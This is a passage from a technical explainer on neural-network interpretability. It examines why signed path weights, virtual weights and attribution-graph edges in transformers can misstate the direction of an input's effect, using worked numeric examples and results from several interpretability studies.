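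*Expanded Gating Ranges Improve Activation Functions* (2024) uses "gate" for the factor that multiplies the total, which for GELU is Φ(a) and lies between 0 and 1. A small change in the total also changes Φ(a), so the factor that multiplies the change is the slope of GELU, not the gate. The paper notes that this slope goes below zero and above one, as does the slope of SiLU, a similar function. For ReLU, the gate and the slope are equal wherever the slope exists.

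For a single GELU unit these reversals are fairly small, because the steepest downward slope is about a ninth of the steepest upward one. They matter most when the units on an input's strongest paths all have moderately negative totals.

### Normalization and attention

Transformers have other nonlinear steps, whose factors depend on many parts of the input at once. Before most layers, a transformer normalizes the residual stream. RMSNorm divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries, and LayerNorm subtracts the mean first. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that an analyst can fold the other parts of LayerNorm into the neighboring weights, but not the division, because the divisor depends on the stream.

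RMSNorm can reverse the sign of a component's effect, even though its divisor is positive, because adding the component to the stream also changes the divisor. Suppose a stream has two entries, (3, 0), and a logit equals the first entry after RMSNorm. The root mean square is about 2.12, so the logit is 3/2.12 ≈ 1.41. If a component adds (1, 4), the stream becomes (4, 4), the root mean square rises to 4, and the logit falls to 1. The component lowers the logit by 0.41 despite having a positive weight to it, because the component's large second entry increases the divisor for both entries.

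Analysts often avoid this complication by holding the divisor at its actual value. In the example, that would credit the component with +1/4 instead of −0.41. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared the fixed-divisor estimate with the true direct effect, which they calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. This figure doesn't measure how often the estimate had the wrong sign.

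They also removed the division by replacing the divisor with a constant in one place at a time and briefly retraining the model after each replacement. This reduced the error to zero. The model lost little accuracy, which suggests that the nonlinearity of the division isn't essential to how GPT-2 predicts text. However, removing the division makes only the direct effect on the logits exact, because effects that run through later layers still pass through MLP units and attention heads. Attribution patching, which uses slopes to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, was not significantly more accurate in the models without LayerNorm than in the original models.

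Attention creates a similar problem. Fixed attention weights can't reverse the sign of a virtual weight, but a feature may also affect how much attention its token receives. Suppose a head takes a weighted average of two tokens' values, −5 and 0, with attention weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Its output is −1. A feature on the first token then raises that token's value from −5 to −4 and its attention weight from 0.2 to 0.6. The output becomes 0.6 × (−4) = −2.4, so the feature lowers the output by 1.4 despite its positive effect on the token's value.

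Many recent language models also have MLP units that multiply two weighted sums of the residual stream, after passing one through an activation such as SiLU. Each factor scales the effect of a change in the other, and reverses its sign if it is negative. Finally, because of the softmax over the logits, a rise in one token's logit lowers the probability of all the others.

### Inputs with no single sign

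Even if we calculate every gate correctly, some inputs raise the output on some samples and lower it on others. Pizarroso and colleagues simulated a simple example:

Y = X₁² − 0.5·X₂ + 0.1·noise

They drew X₁, X₂ and the noise from a standard normal distribution, added a third input, X₃, that has no effect on Y, and trained a network with ten hidden units. They then calculated the slope of the network's output in each input at every sample:

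| Input | Mean slope | Standard deviation of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | About 0 | About 2 |
| X₂ | About −0.5 | About 0 |
| X₃ | About 0 | About 0.03 |

(Their text gives the mean for X₂ as 0.5, but the formula and their own plot both make it negative.)

X₁ accounts for about 88% of the variance of Y, since the variance of X₁² is 2 and the total variance of Y is 2.26. Its mean slope makes it look as irrelevant as X₃ because the slope of X₁² is 2·X₁, which is positive on about half the samples and negative on the other half, and the two halves cancel in the mean. A path-weight score for X₁ has to be a single number. If that number is nonzero, it has the wrong sign on about half the samples, and if it is zero, it suggests that X₁ has no effect.

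The standard deviation distinguishes X₁ from X₃, and Pizarroso and colleagues recommend reading it alongside the mean. A standard deviation well above zero shows that the effect varies, but not that its sign changes. For example, a slope that varies between 1 and 5 is always positive. The share of samples with a positive slope is more useful for finding the direction of the effect.

The second example uses almost five years of daily data on electricity demand in Madrid. The slope of demand in temperature is negative on cold days, when warmer weather means less heating, and positive on hot days, when it means more air conditioning. The network learned both slopes. Anyone planning power supplies needs to know which one applies on a given day, but an overall sign would depend mostly on how many cold and hot days were in the data.

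Reporting one sign per input can hide an effect that changes direction. Pizarroso and colleagues also trained a network to tell apart three species of iris. From the negative mean slope, they conclude that *versicolor* becomes more probable as petals get shorter and narrower. But *setosa* has the smallest petals and *virginica* the largest, with *versicolor* in between. As petals grow from the size of *setosa* to that of *virginica*, a good classifier should first raise the probability of *versicolor* and then lower it. A single sign makes sense for *setosa* because it is at one end of the range, and for that species they found that the path-weight scores looked similar to the mean slopes.

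In the small network, the sign of the average effect depends on which samples we average over. Raising x from 0 to 1 changes the output by −1 when g is 0 and by +2 when g is 1. If g is 0 in two thirds of the samples and 1 in the rest, the average effect is zero. It is negative if g is 0 in more than two thirds of the samples and positive if g is 0 in fewer.

### When the sign can be trusted

The weights alone sometimes determine the direction of an effect. Suppose every activation function in the network is nondecreasing. If no path from an input to the output has a negative weight, raising that input while holding the others fixed can't lower the output. If no path from the input has a positive weight, raising it can't raise the output.

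An activation that never decreases has a slope of zero or more, so no gate is negative. Each term of the output's slope is then a path weight of zero or more multiplied by gates, so the sum can't be negative. This holds at every point between the input's old value and its new one, so the output can't fall as the input rises, however large the change. ReLU has no slope at zero, but the argument still works because the output is continuous there and a straight line between two inputs crosses only a finite number of points where a gate switches. Gonon and colleagues use the same reasoning to extend a bound from small changes to large ones.

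In the small network, g has a single path, with weight +6, so raising g never lowers the output. It may leave the output unchanged, as when g rises from 0 to 1 with x at 0. The paths from x have weights +3 and −1, so the condition fails, and we have already seen that raising x can either raise or lower the output.

For inputs with paths of both signs, we can at least limit the slope. Suppose every gate lies between 0 and 1, as with ReLU and the logistic function. Let P be the sum of the input's positive path weights, and N the sum of its negative ones. Then

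N ≤ slope ≤ P

A product of numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1, so a path of weight +3 contributes between 0 and +3, and a path of weight −1 contributes between −1 and 0. Adding these ranges gives the bounds.

The slope of the output with respect to x is always between −1 and +3. It is −1 at x = 1 and g = 0, where only h₂ is on, and +3 at x = −1 and g = 2, where only h₁ is on. The change in the output is the average slope over the interval multiplied by the change in x, so raising x by 5 changes the output by between −5 and +15 for any fixed g.

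An analyst who has already computed the path-weight score S needs only one more calculation to get these bounds. Replace every weight by its absolute value and multiply the matrices again, which gives the sum of the absolute path weights, A. Then

P = (S + A)/2 and N = (S − A)/2

For x, S is 2 and A is 4, which again gives +3 and −1. If A equals S or −S, all the paths with nonzero weight have the same sign, so comparing A with S also checks the first condition. This condition seldom holds by chance. If an input has ten paths with random signs, the probability that all ten agree is 1 in 512. Designers who need to guarantee the direction of an effect can do so by restricting the signs of the weights during training.

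Both results depend on the activation function. Nemotron's squared ReLU never decreases, so the condition on signs still holds, but the bounds fail because its slope is 2a for a positive total a, which has no upper limit. With GELU, neither result holds as stated. If we replaced both ReLUs in the small network with GELUs, the bounds on the slope of x would widen to about −1.5 and +3.5. The slope in g could be anywhere from about −0.8 to +6.8, so its single positive path would no longer guarantee the direction of its effect.

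The bounds can also be much wider than the range of slopes that occur, because they allow any combination of open and closed gates. For 6x − 5·ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(−x), the bounds are −10 and +6, although the slope is always 1. In deep networks, the sums of absolute path weights can be very large. Gonon and colleagues used such a sum, taken over all inputs, to bound the test error of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, and the bound was about 30 orders of magnitude too large to match the actual error. Their framework covers biases, skip connections and max pooling (which passes on only the largest of several values), but not attention, where the weights that the head gives to each token also change with the input.

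## Testing whether large weights matter on real data

Real inputs may never open some of a network's gates, so a language model can contain large weights that have almost no effect on any text people give it. It is impossible to tell which ones these are from the weights alone. Most work on this problem concerns interference weights, the virtual weights that serve no purpose or do harm.

### Why unrelated features get large weights

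A residual stream with 256 entries can hold at most 256 directions at right angles to each other. A model may use many thousands of features, in which case some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that reading the stream along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are active at the time.

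Take five features in a stream with two entries, with their vectors spaced evenly around a circle like the corners of a pentagon. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found this arrangement in small trained networks. Suppose the network only has to pass each feature on unchanged. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. With vectors of length 1, it gets these weights instead:

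| From one feature to | Angle between the vectors | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0° | 1 |
| Each of its two neighbors | 72° | +0.31 |
| Each of the other two | 144° | −0.81 |

The weight of −0.81 is almost as large in magnitude as the useful weight, but it serves no purpose. It does no harm while only one feature is active. If that feature has the value 1, a bias of −0.31 and a ReLU set the other four outputs to zero, and the feature comes out as 0.69. If two features at 144° are both active with the value 1, each has a total of 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, and the ReLU sets both outputs to zero. Training minimizes the average error, and these collisions add little to it if they are rare.

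The same thing happens to weights between different features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah worked out how much one weight interferes with another. Suppose a network needs a weight of +10 from feature i to a later feature j. This changes the weight between any other pair of features, k and l, by 10 times the overlap of i with k times the overlap of j with l. If these overlaps are 0.3 and −0.5, the weight from k to l changes by 10 × 0.3 × (−0.5) = −1.5, even if k and l are unrelated.

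Interference can also be useful. Olah noted this possibility for weights, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between strongly correlated features can strengthen the signal. If two features usually occur together, one is evidence for the other, so we can't dismiss a weight just because it comes from overlapping directions.

### A toy model with a known answer

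Olah and colleagues chose tasks with known ideal weights so that they could be certain which weights were interference. In the simplest task, a network had to pass 100 features through a layer with 20 dimensions and recover them, with each feature active 2% of the time. They trained two copies from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

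The useful weights were easy to spot in this network because they were the largest. In real models, useful and interference weights overlap in size, so the researchers made a harder task with 128 features and 16 dimensions. The network had to learn

y = ReLU(A·x − 0.1)

where A is a known matrix of weights between 0 and 1, most of them zero. It first compressed x with one matrix, W_down, and then expanded the result with another, W_up, so its virtual weights were U = W_up · W_down. This time, no cutoff on size could separate the useful weights from the rest.

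They considered two main definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the ideal weight. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it does not raise the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimizes. Suppose the ideal weight is 0.8 and the network has learned 0.5. Under the first definition, this weight contains −0.3 of interference, while under the second, the whole weight is useful if removing it raises the loss.

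Nobody knows the ideal weights of a language model, so the definition based on loss is easier to apply in practice. But it requires a separate test for each weight, and the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features.

Interference weights are still real connections. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. If such an input activates two features that never occur together in ordinary data, the weight between them takes effect with its full size and sign.

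### Measuring the weights of a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson, in their Transformer Circuits Thread study of a tiny language model, applied the loss test to a trained transformer. The model has a single layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream with 256 entries. They trained it on English text and code, and fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP. The model has no normalization, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices. There are six kinds:

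| Link | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to logit, through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions to attention score | 104.9 million |

The links total about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters. For example, the almost 17 million direct links from tokens to logits depend on only 2.1 million trained parameters, so training could not set each link separately.

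Turner and colleagues scored these weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* measures how much a weight moves the model's output distribution. For a weight w to the logit of token j, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · p_j · (1 − p_j)]

Here s is the activation of the weight's source, p_j is the probability that the model gives token j, and E is the average over the data. The result is in nats, the same unit as the model's loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the actual next token.

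A large weight can have low effectiveness if its target is never a plausible next token. When s is 1, a weight of +4 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008. A weight of +1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, 10,000 times as much. Because the formula squares the weight, effectiveness doesn't show whether the weight raises or lowers the logit.

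*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. At a single position in the text, removing a weight to the logit of token j changes the loss by

ln(1 − p_j · (1 − e^(−s·w))) + s·w

where the final s·w counts only if j is the token that comes next. Take a weight of +1 with s at 1 and p_j at 0.2. If j comes next, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86. If another token comes next, removing it lowers the loss by 0.14. So at positions like these, the weight is helpful on average if j comes next more than about 13.5% of the time.

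A weight's helpfulness can have the opposite sign from its influence. If a token seldom comes next, a negative weight that lowers its logit is helpful, and a positive weight that raises it is harmful.

One of the study's examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model can complete by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to a logit goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight only makes the predictions worse. Its positive sign is correct, since "IN" does directly raise the logit of "utions". But the other routes lower that logit so much that the weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size put "T" first and "E" second, and all the top tokens were plausible endings in capital letters.

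Large weights can also be useful. A feature for Chinese text has its largest positive weights to the Chinese full stop and to byte tokens that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights are to tokens such as " European" and " fran". These connections make sense, and the large positive ones are helpful. Sorting the connections by effectiveness instead of weight barely changes the list.

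For another feature, which responds mainly to the ends of French words, the largest weights go to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some of the feature's most harmful weights stay near the top, mixed in with helpful ones. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the output, and harmful weights change it too, so sorting this way can't filter them out.

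### A feature that is active despite a negative weight

The study's best example of a misleading sign is a feature that is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in lists of declarations in computer code, and weakly active on some whitespace tokens. Those whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights to the feature, and the newline token has a weak positive weight, as many other tokens do. From the feature's activity, we might expect small positive weights for the whitespace tokens and a large positive one for the newline token.

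The largest positive weights, which come from positions in the text, are misleading too. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the inputs from the two routes almost cancel. Across 271 stretches of text, their sum never exceeded about 30% of the input needed to turn the feature on.

The input that turns the feature on comes through attention from earlier tokens such as "public" and ");". Newline and whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of it, so the direct weight from the current token only has to tell them apart. Some invented numbers show how this works, for a feature that turns on when its total exceeds 10:

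| Current token | Direct weight | Input through attention | Total | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | +0.5 | 14 | 14.5 | On |
| Space | −3 | 14 | 11 | On, but weaker |
| "the" | +1 | 2 | 3 | Off |

The negative weight of the space is correct as a *direct effect*, the effect along one chosen route. If we replace a newline with a space and hold the input through attention fixed, the total falls by 3.5, as the direct weights imply. But if we replace the space with "the", the total falls by 8 and the feature turns off, although the direct weights imply a rise of 4. The fall of 8 is the *total effect*, which includes the change in attention.

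A negative weight can also matter when the feature is off. Suppose the space receives only 12 through attention. Its total is then 9, and the feature is off. The slope of the feature's activation is zero, so a score based on the slope would be zero for this weight. Without the weight, the total would be 12 and the feature would turn on. Turner and colleagues therefore calculated the activation with and without each weight to a feature, instead of using the slope. When they sorted this feature's weights by effectiveness, those from the whitespace tokens and the newline ranked highest.

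### How many weights the model can lose

To see how much of the model consists of ineffective weights, Turner and colleagues removed the weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

For comparison, the model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing every token with equal probability would give 8.32. So the model keeps nearly all its ability after losing 85% of its virtual weights. Removing the smallest weights first did more damage at every level. But keeping only the most effective 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, severely damaged the predictions.

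The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful. Within each of the six kinds, the most effective helpful weight in a sample of 1,111 was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

There were also far too many helpful weights to read one by one. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness. They suspect that choosing better units would give a sparser description than finding a better way to score the weights between the current units.

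These are averages, so a weight that matters only on rare inputs can have a low value. The 85% cutoff removed every weight with an effectiveness below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. It would remove a weight that shifts the output by 0.07 nats on only one token in 100 million, because that weight's average is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. A low average is therefore a good reason to leave a weight out of a general description of the model, but a weaker reason to ignore it on a particular input.

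Testing weights one at a time also misses effects that depend on several weights together, as *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and two weights of +7 together give the correct token a lead of 14. Removing either weight leaves a lead of 7 and raises the loss by only 0.001, so each would look almost useless when tested alone. Removing both raises the loss by 0.69.

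### Cheaper screens for larger models

Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness this thoroughly takes too much computation on a large model. Ameisen and colleagues used a method that needs less computation on their 18-layer model. After finding that many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game went to features with no obvious connection to games, they sampled 1,000 features and checked which of their connections were ever in use across about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together.

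They suggest adjusting each virtual weight for how often its two features are active together. Write V_ik for the virtual weight from feature i to a later feature k, and a_i and a_k for their activations. The *expected residual attribution*, or ERA, is

ERA = E[gate_k · a_i] · V_ik

where the gate of feature k is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise. This is the average contribution along the direct route, counting only the tokens on which the later feature is active. Weak activations often have no clear meaning, so a second version, the *target-weighted* ERA or TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the later feature is strongly active:

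TWERA = (E[a_k · a_i] / E[a_k]) · V_ik

Suppose feature k is active on 2% of tokens with an activation of 3, and feature i is active on half of those tokens with an activation of 4. If V_ik is 0.2, the ERA is 0.01 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.008, and the TWERA is (0.12 / 0.06) × 0.2 = 0.4. A weight of +5 between two features that are never active together scores zero on both measures.

When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them were interpretable. But some tiny virtual weights ranked high because their features were so often active together. So besides filtering out interference, TWERA can change which of the remaining connections look important.

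Neither screen can correct a sign, because feature activations are never negative and both formulas multiply the virtual weight by zero or a positive number. Both also work badly for inhibition. If a strong negative weight from feature i to feature k keeps k off whenever i is active, the two features are never active together, and the weight scores zero despite its strong effect. Any screen that uses only tokens on which both features are active can therefore miss inputs that lower an output.

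Suppose that in the small network, f(x, g) = 3·ReLU(x + 2g − 2) − ReLU(x), x is always 1, and g is 0 on 90% of samples and 1 on the rest. The unit h₁ is on only when g is 1, so the ERA from x to h₁ is 0.1, and the ERA from x to h₂ is 1. Multiplying these by the output weights and adding gives 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 1 = −0.7, compared with a path-weight score of +2. The new sign is right for the 90% of samples on which the slope is −1, and wrong for the 10% on which it is +2. If g were always 0, the screen would remove the path through h₁ and give the exact slope.

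Arora and colleagues rebuilt the harder toy model and found methods that recovered its known weights far better than raw weights, ERA or TWERA did. One was expected gradients, which averages slopes at random points between two inputs. Another trains a score for each weight so that the network still works when only its top-scoring weights remain. Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness gave results quite similar to those of a modified form of ERA in their transformer, so the gap may be smaller there. Neither study compared all these methods on a trained language model.

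Some evidence suggests that TWERA helps predict real effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that are both active on the word "green" and both raise the logits of green-related tokens. When they asked the model for the color of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the second did nothing. TWERA linked the second feature to features for hexadecimal color codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

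They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to find it. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is expected from guessing, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only texts that activated each feature. It scored 0.446 when it also saw the tokens whose logits each feature raises most, and 0.381 when it saw the TWERA connections instead of those tokens. Ten groups provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that we can learn little about what a feature does from its direct weights to the logits.

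### Training for sparse connections

Another response to interference is to train networks with fewer connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most weights forced to zero. For a set of simple tasks, the parts of the network needed for each task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary transformers with a similar loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights in such models and found that far more of them had an interpretation that held up on new text than in ordinary models of comparable size.

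Researchers can also leave the original model unchanged and train a transcoder with sparse connections. During training, a mask sets most of the virtual weights between transcoder features to zero, so each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This targets interference directly, because training keeps a connection only if it improves the transcoder's reconstruction.

A replication of the work on sparse transformers, cited by Turner and colleagues, found that the small circuits can misrepresent how the model computes its output. Sparse connections also don't remove the problem with closed gates. The small network has only five nonzero connection weights, but its score for x can still have the wrong sign.

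## Scoring paths on one input with the nonlinearities held fixed

The weights alone don't show which gates will be open, but we can run the network on any one input and record the value of every gate. If we treat those values as constants, the network becomes linear, so its path weights add up exactly. In a transformer, we must also treat the attention weights and normalization divisors as constants. Researchers call this *freezing* the nonlinearities, and many current methods for tracing how a language model produced an output depend on it.

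The frozen network has the same output as the original on the input where we recorded the gates. On other inputs their outputs can differ, which matters because we measure signed influence by comparing two inputs.

### From path weights to gradient times input

With the gates frozen, the slope of the output in x_i is the sum of the weights of its open paths. Multiplying this slope by the input's value gives *gradient times input*:

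gradient times input = x_i · Σ_p A(p) · W(p)

W(p) is again the weight of path p, and A(p) is the product of its gates. In a ReLU network, these scores add up to the output if we include the paths that start from biases.

Take the small network, f(x, g) = 3·ReLU(x + 2g − 2) − ReLU(x), at x = 2.5 and g = 0. The total in h₁ is 0.5, so both hidden units are on, and the frozen network is 3·(x + 2g − 2) − x = 2x + 6g − 6. Its output has three parts:

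| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| x | 2 × 2.5 = +5 |
| g | 6 × 0 = 0 |
| Bias of h₁ | 3 × (−2) = −6 |
| Total | −1 |

The total is right, but +5 is not the effect of x. Setting x to 0 in the original network raises the output from −1 to 0, so having x at 2.5 instead of 0 lowers the output by 1. Setting x to 0 in the frozen network gives −6, because the gate of h₁ stays open and the unit passes on its total of −2, whereas a real ReLU never outputs a negative number. The bias contributes −6 only because x opened the gate, but gradient times input assigns none of this contribution to x.

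The same comparison at three values of x, with g at 0, shows when freezing helps:

| x | Change in the output from x = 0 | Path-weight score times x | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| 2.5 | −1 | +5 | +5 |
| 4 | +2 | +8 | +8 |

At x = 1, gradient times input leaves out the closed path, which corrects the sign. At x = 2.5 and x = 4, all the paths are open, so the two scores agree, but both have the wrong sign at 2.5 and the wrong size at 4. Gradient times input equals the change in output as the input moves from zero to its actual value if no gate on the input's paths switches along the way, but here h₁ switches at x = 2.

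The slope is correct at x = 2.5, so it can guide a decision about whether to increase x slightly. For example, raising x to 2.6 raises the output by 0.2.

With smooth activations, we can freeze a unit using either its slope or the ratio of its output to its total. The two are equal for ReLU, but not for SiLU, which multiplies the total a by the logistic function σ(a). At a = −2, the output of SiLU is −0.24, the ratio is 0.12 and the slope is −0.09. If one input supplies the whole total, the ratio gives it a contribution of −2 × 0.12 = −0.24, which is exactly the change in output as the total goes from 0 to −2. The slope gives −2 × (−0.09) = +0.18, which has the wrong sign. But if the total rises a little from −2, the slope correctly predicts a fall in output, while the ratio predicts a rise.

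### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used freezing to draw *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of how one prompt leads to one predicted token. They first build a copy of the model for that prompt, in which transcoder features replace the MLP layers, and the attention weights and normalization divisors keep their values from the original model. Constant error terms make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output. On that prompt, the copy reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly, and its only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar procedure to Gemma 3 4B, a model that takes images as well as text.

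The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. For a feature s with activation a_s, the edge to a later node t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where w is the sum of the virtual weights over all routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. A route through an attention head includes the head's attention weight on this prompt. An inactive feature has no edges, so interference weights from features that are off drop out.

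The edge between two features can change sign from one prompt to the next. Suppose a feature with an activation of 5 reaches a later token through two heads, with virtual weights of +2 and −4. If the heads' attention weights are 0.5 and 0.1 on one prompt, the edge is 5 × (1 − 0.4) = +3. If the attention weights are 0.1 and 0.5 on another, it is 5 × (0.2 − 2) = −9.

The edges into a feature add up to its total on this prompt, so a positive edge means that the source raises the target's total, compared with the source being at zero and everything else staying the same. The effect on the target's activation can be larger or smaller than the edge. Suppose a feature has a total of 5 and passes it on only if it exceeds 3. Removing an edge of +1 lowers the feature's activation from 5 to 4, but removing an edge of +2.5 lowers it to 0.

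A single edge's contribution can also exceed the whole activation of its target. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, built a similar graph for GPT-2 small and studied a target feature that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributed 104% of the target's activation at the first "1", 103% at "2" and 314% at "3". At "3", the inner bracket has closed, and a closing-bracket feature subtracts much of the excess.

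To tell whether a feature favors one token over another, we have to compare its edges to both logits, because a feature that raises one logit might raise the other more. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found that basketball features have positive edges to the logit of "basketball" and negative edges to that of "football". Together these edges favor "basketball" over "football".

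### Indirect influence has no sign

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output through all paths. First they replace every edge with its absolute value, or set the negative edges to zero. They then divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that a node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the total over paths of every length is

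B = A + A² + A³ + …

No entry of B can be negative, so B does not show whether an influence is positive or negative. Suppose one feature is the only input to two others, which are the only inputs to a logit, through edges of +3 and −3. If the first feature drives both equally, its effects on the logit cancel, but its influence in B is still 1 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 1, the highest possible value. Its influence would also be 1 if both edges to the logit were +3.

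They use this ranking to prune the graph, by default keeping the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the logits. The remaining edges keep their signs. But a feature may survive pruning because it strongly lowers the logit, and summing only the remaining edges can give the wrong sign if the pruned ones mostly have the opposite sign.

Arora and colleagues use a formula that keeps the sign over longer routes. They trace MLP units directly, without a transcoder, and define the flow through the edge from s to t as

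flow = (contribution of s to t ÷ activation of t) × (score of t for the output)

If a source contributes +4 to a unit's activation of 10, and the unit's own score for the output is −5, the flow from the source through the unit is 0.4 × (−5) = −2. The source therefore lowers the output by this route, even though its edge to the unit is positive.

Dividing by the activation also matters because MLP units, unlike transcoder features, can have negative activations. Shone and Dunlap describe a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the residual stream on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The unit does this only when its activation is negative, which reverses the sign of the output vector it adds. A score based on the output vector alone would therefore have the wrong sign on both prompts, and multiplying the weight by the activation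 corrects it.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

To test their influence scores, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman rank correlation between influence and the size of the change was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs find features that matter, but it doesn't test the direction of their influence, because the comparison used absolute values for both measures.

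*DifFRACT* (2026) describes a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], which also used absolute values. Features with more predicted influence tended to have larger effects, but features with the same predicted influence had widely different effects.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) does compare the signs of edges with the effects of perturbations. For graphs of 300 conversations, the researchers perturbed the source of each of the 40 strongest cross-layer edges and recorded the change in the target's total. The sign of the change matched the sign of the edge almost 100% of the time on average, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. This is evidence that the signs of strong edges are reliable, though strong edges are also the easiest to get right. The test measures only the target's total, so it doesn't show whether the model's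 output moves in the expected direction.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that experiments on direct edges are "nearly forced" to succeed if the attention weights stay frozen. The edge is a linear effect of one feature on another, and the intervention repeats the same calculation. Testing the later steps is more informative. If feature A raises B, B raises C, and C raises a token's logit, then suppressing A will almost automatically lower B, but C and the logit might not fall.

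In the case studies, suppressing groups of features usually had the expected effects downstream, but the interventions often had to be large. On a prompt that the model completes with "DAG", the rest of an acronym, reversing the sign of the activation of a feature for saying something with "A" as its second letter hardly changed the output, but multiplying the activation by −5 had an effect. Such a large change gives weaker evidence of what the feature did at its original activation.

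Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same perturbations to the frozen copy and the original model and compared the resulting changes. One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity between the changes was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The mismatch grew over the following layers, especially in the size of the changes. They suspect that the frozen normalization is part of the reason, since the perturbation changes the divisors in the original model but not in the copy.

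A close match on the original prompt doesn't rule this out. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that how well a transcoder reconstructs each MLP's output can diverge from how well a model made of transcoders replaces the original. Signed influence requires the replacement model to respond correctly to changes, and the error terms can't ensure that because they are constants.

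### Effects on attention and on inactive features

In the small network at x = 2.5, freezing leaves out the effect of x on a gate. In a transformer, it also leaves out the effect of each feature on where the model attends. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to study planning, states that the frozen direct effects are exact but don't account for the effect on attention.

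The error can reverse a score's sign. In the earlier attention example, the feature lowered the head's output by 1.4, but freezing the attention weight at 0.2 gives the feature a score of +0.2 because it raises the token's value by 1.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should complete with "Sally". The graph contains edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" comes before it. The first "Aunt" may therefore get little credit, even though changing it to "Uncle" could change the prediction.

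The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, their graph traced the answer "B" to features for the letter B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases where the interesting computation happens in attention.

Analysts can study the attention weights separately. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from one token to another is a sum over pairs of features, one on each token:

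attention score = Σ a_i · a_j · (fixed weight for the pair)

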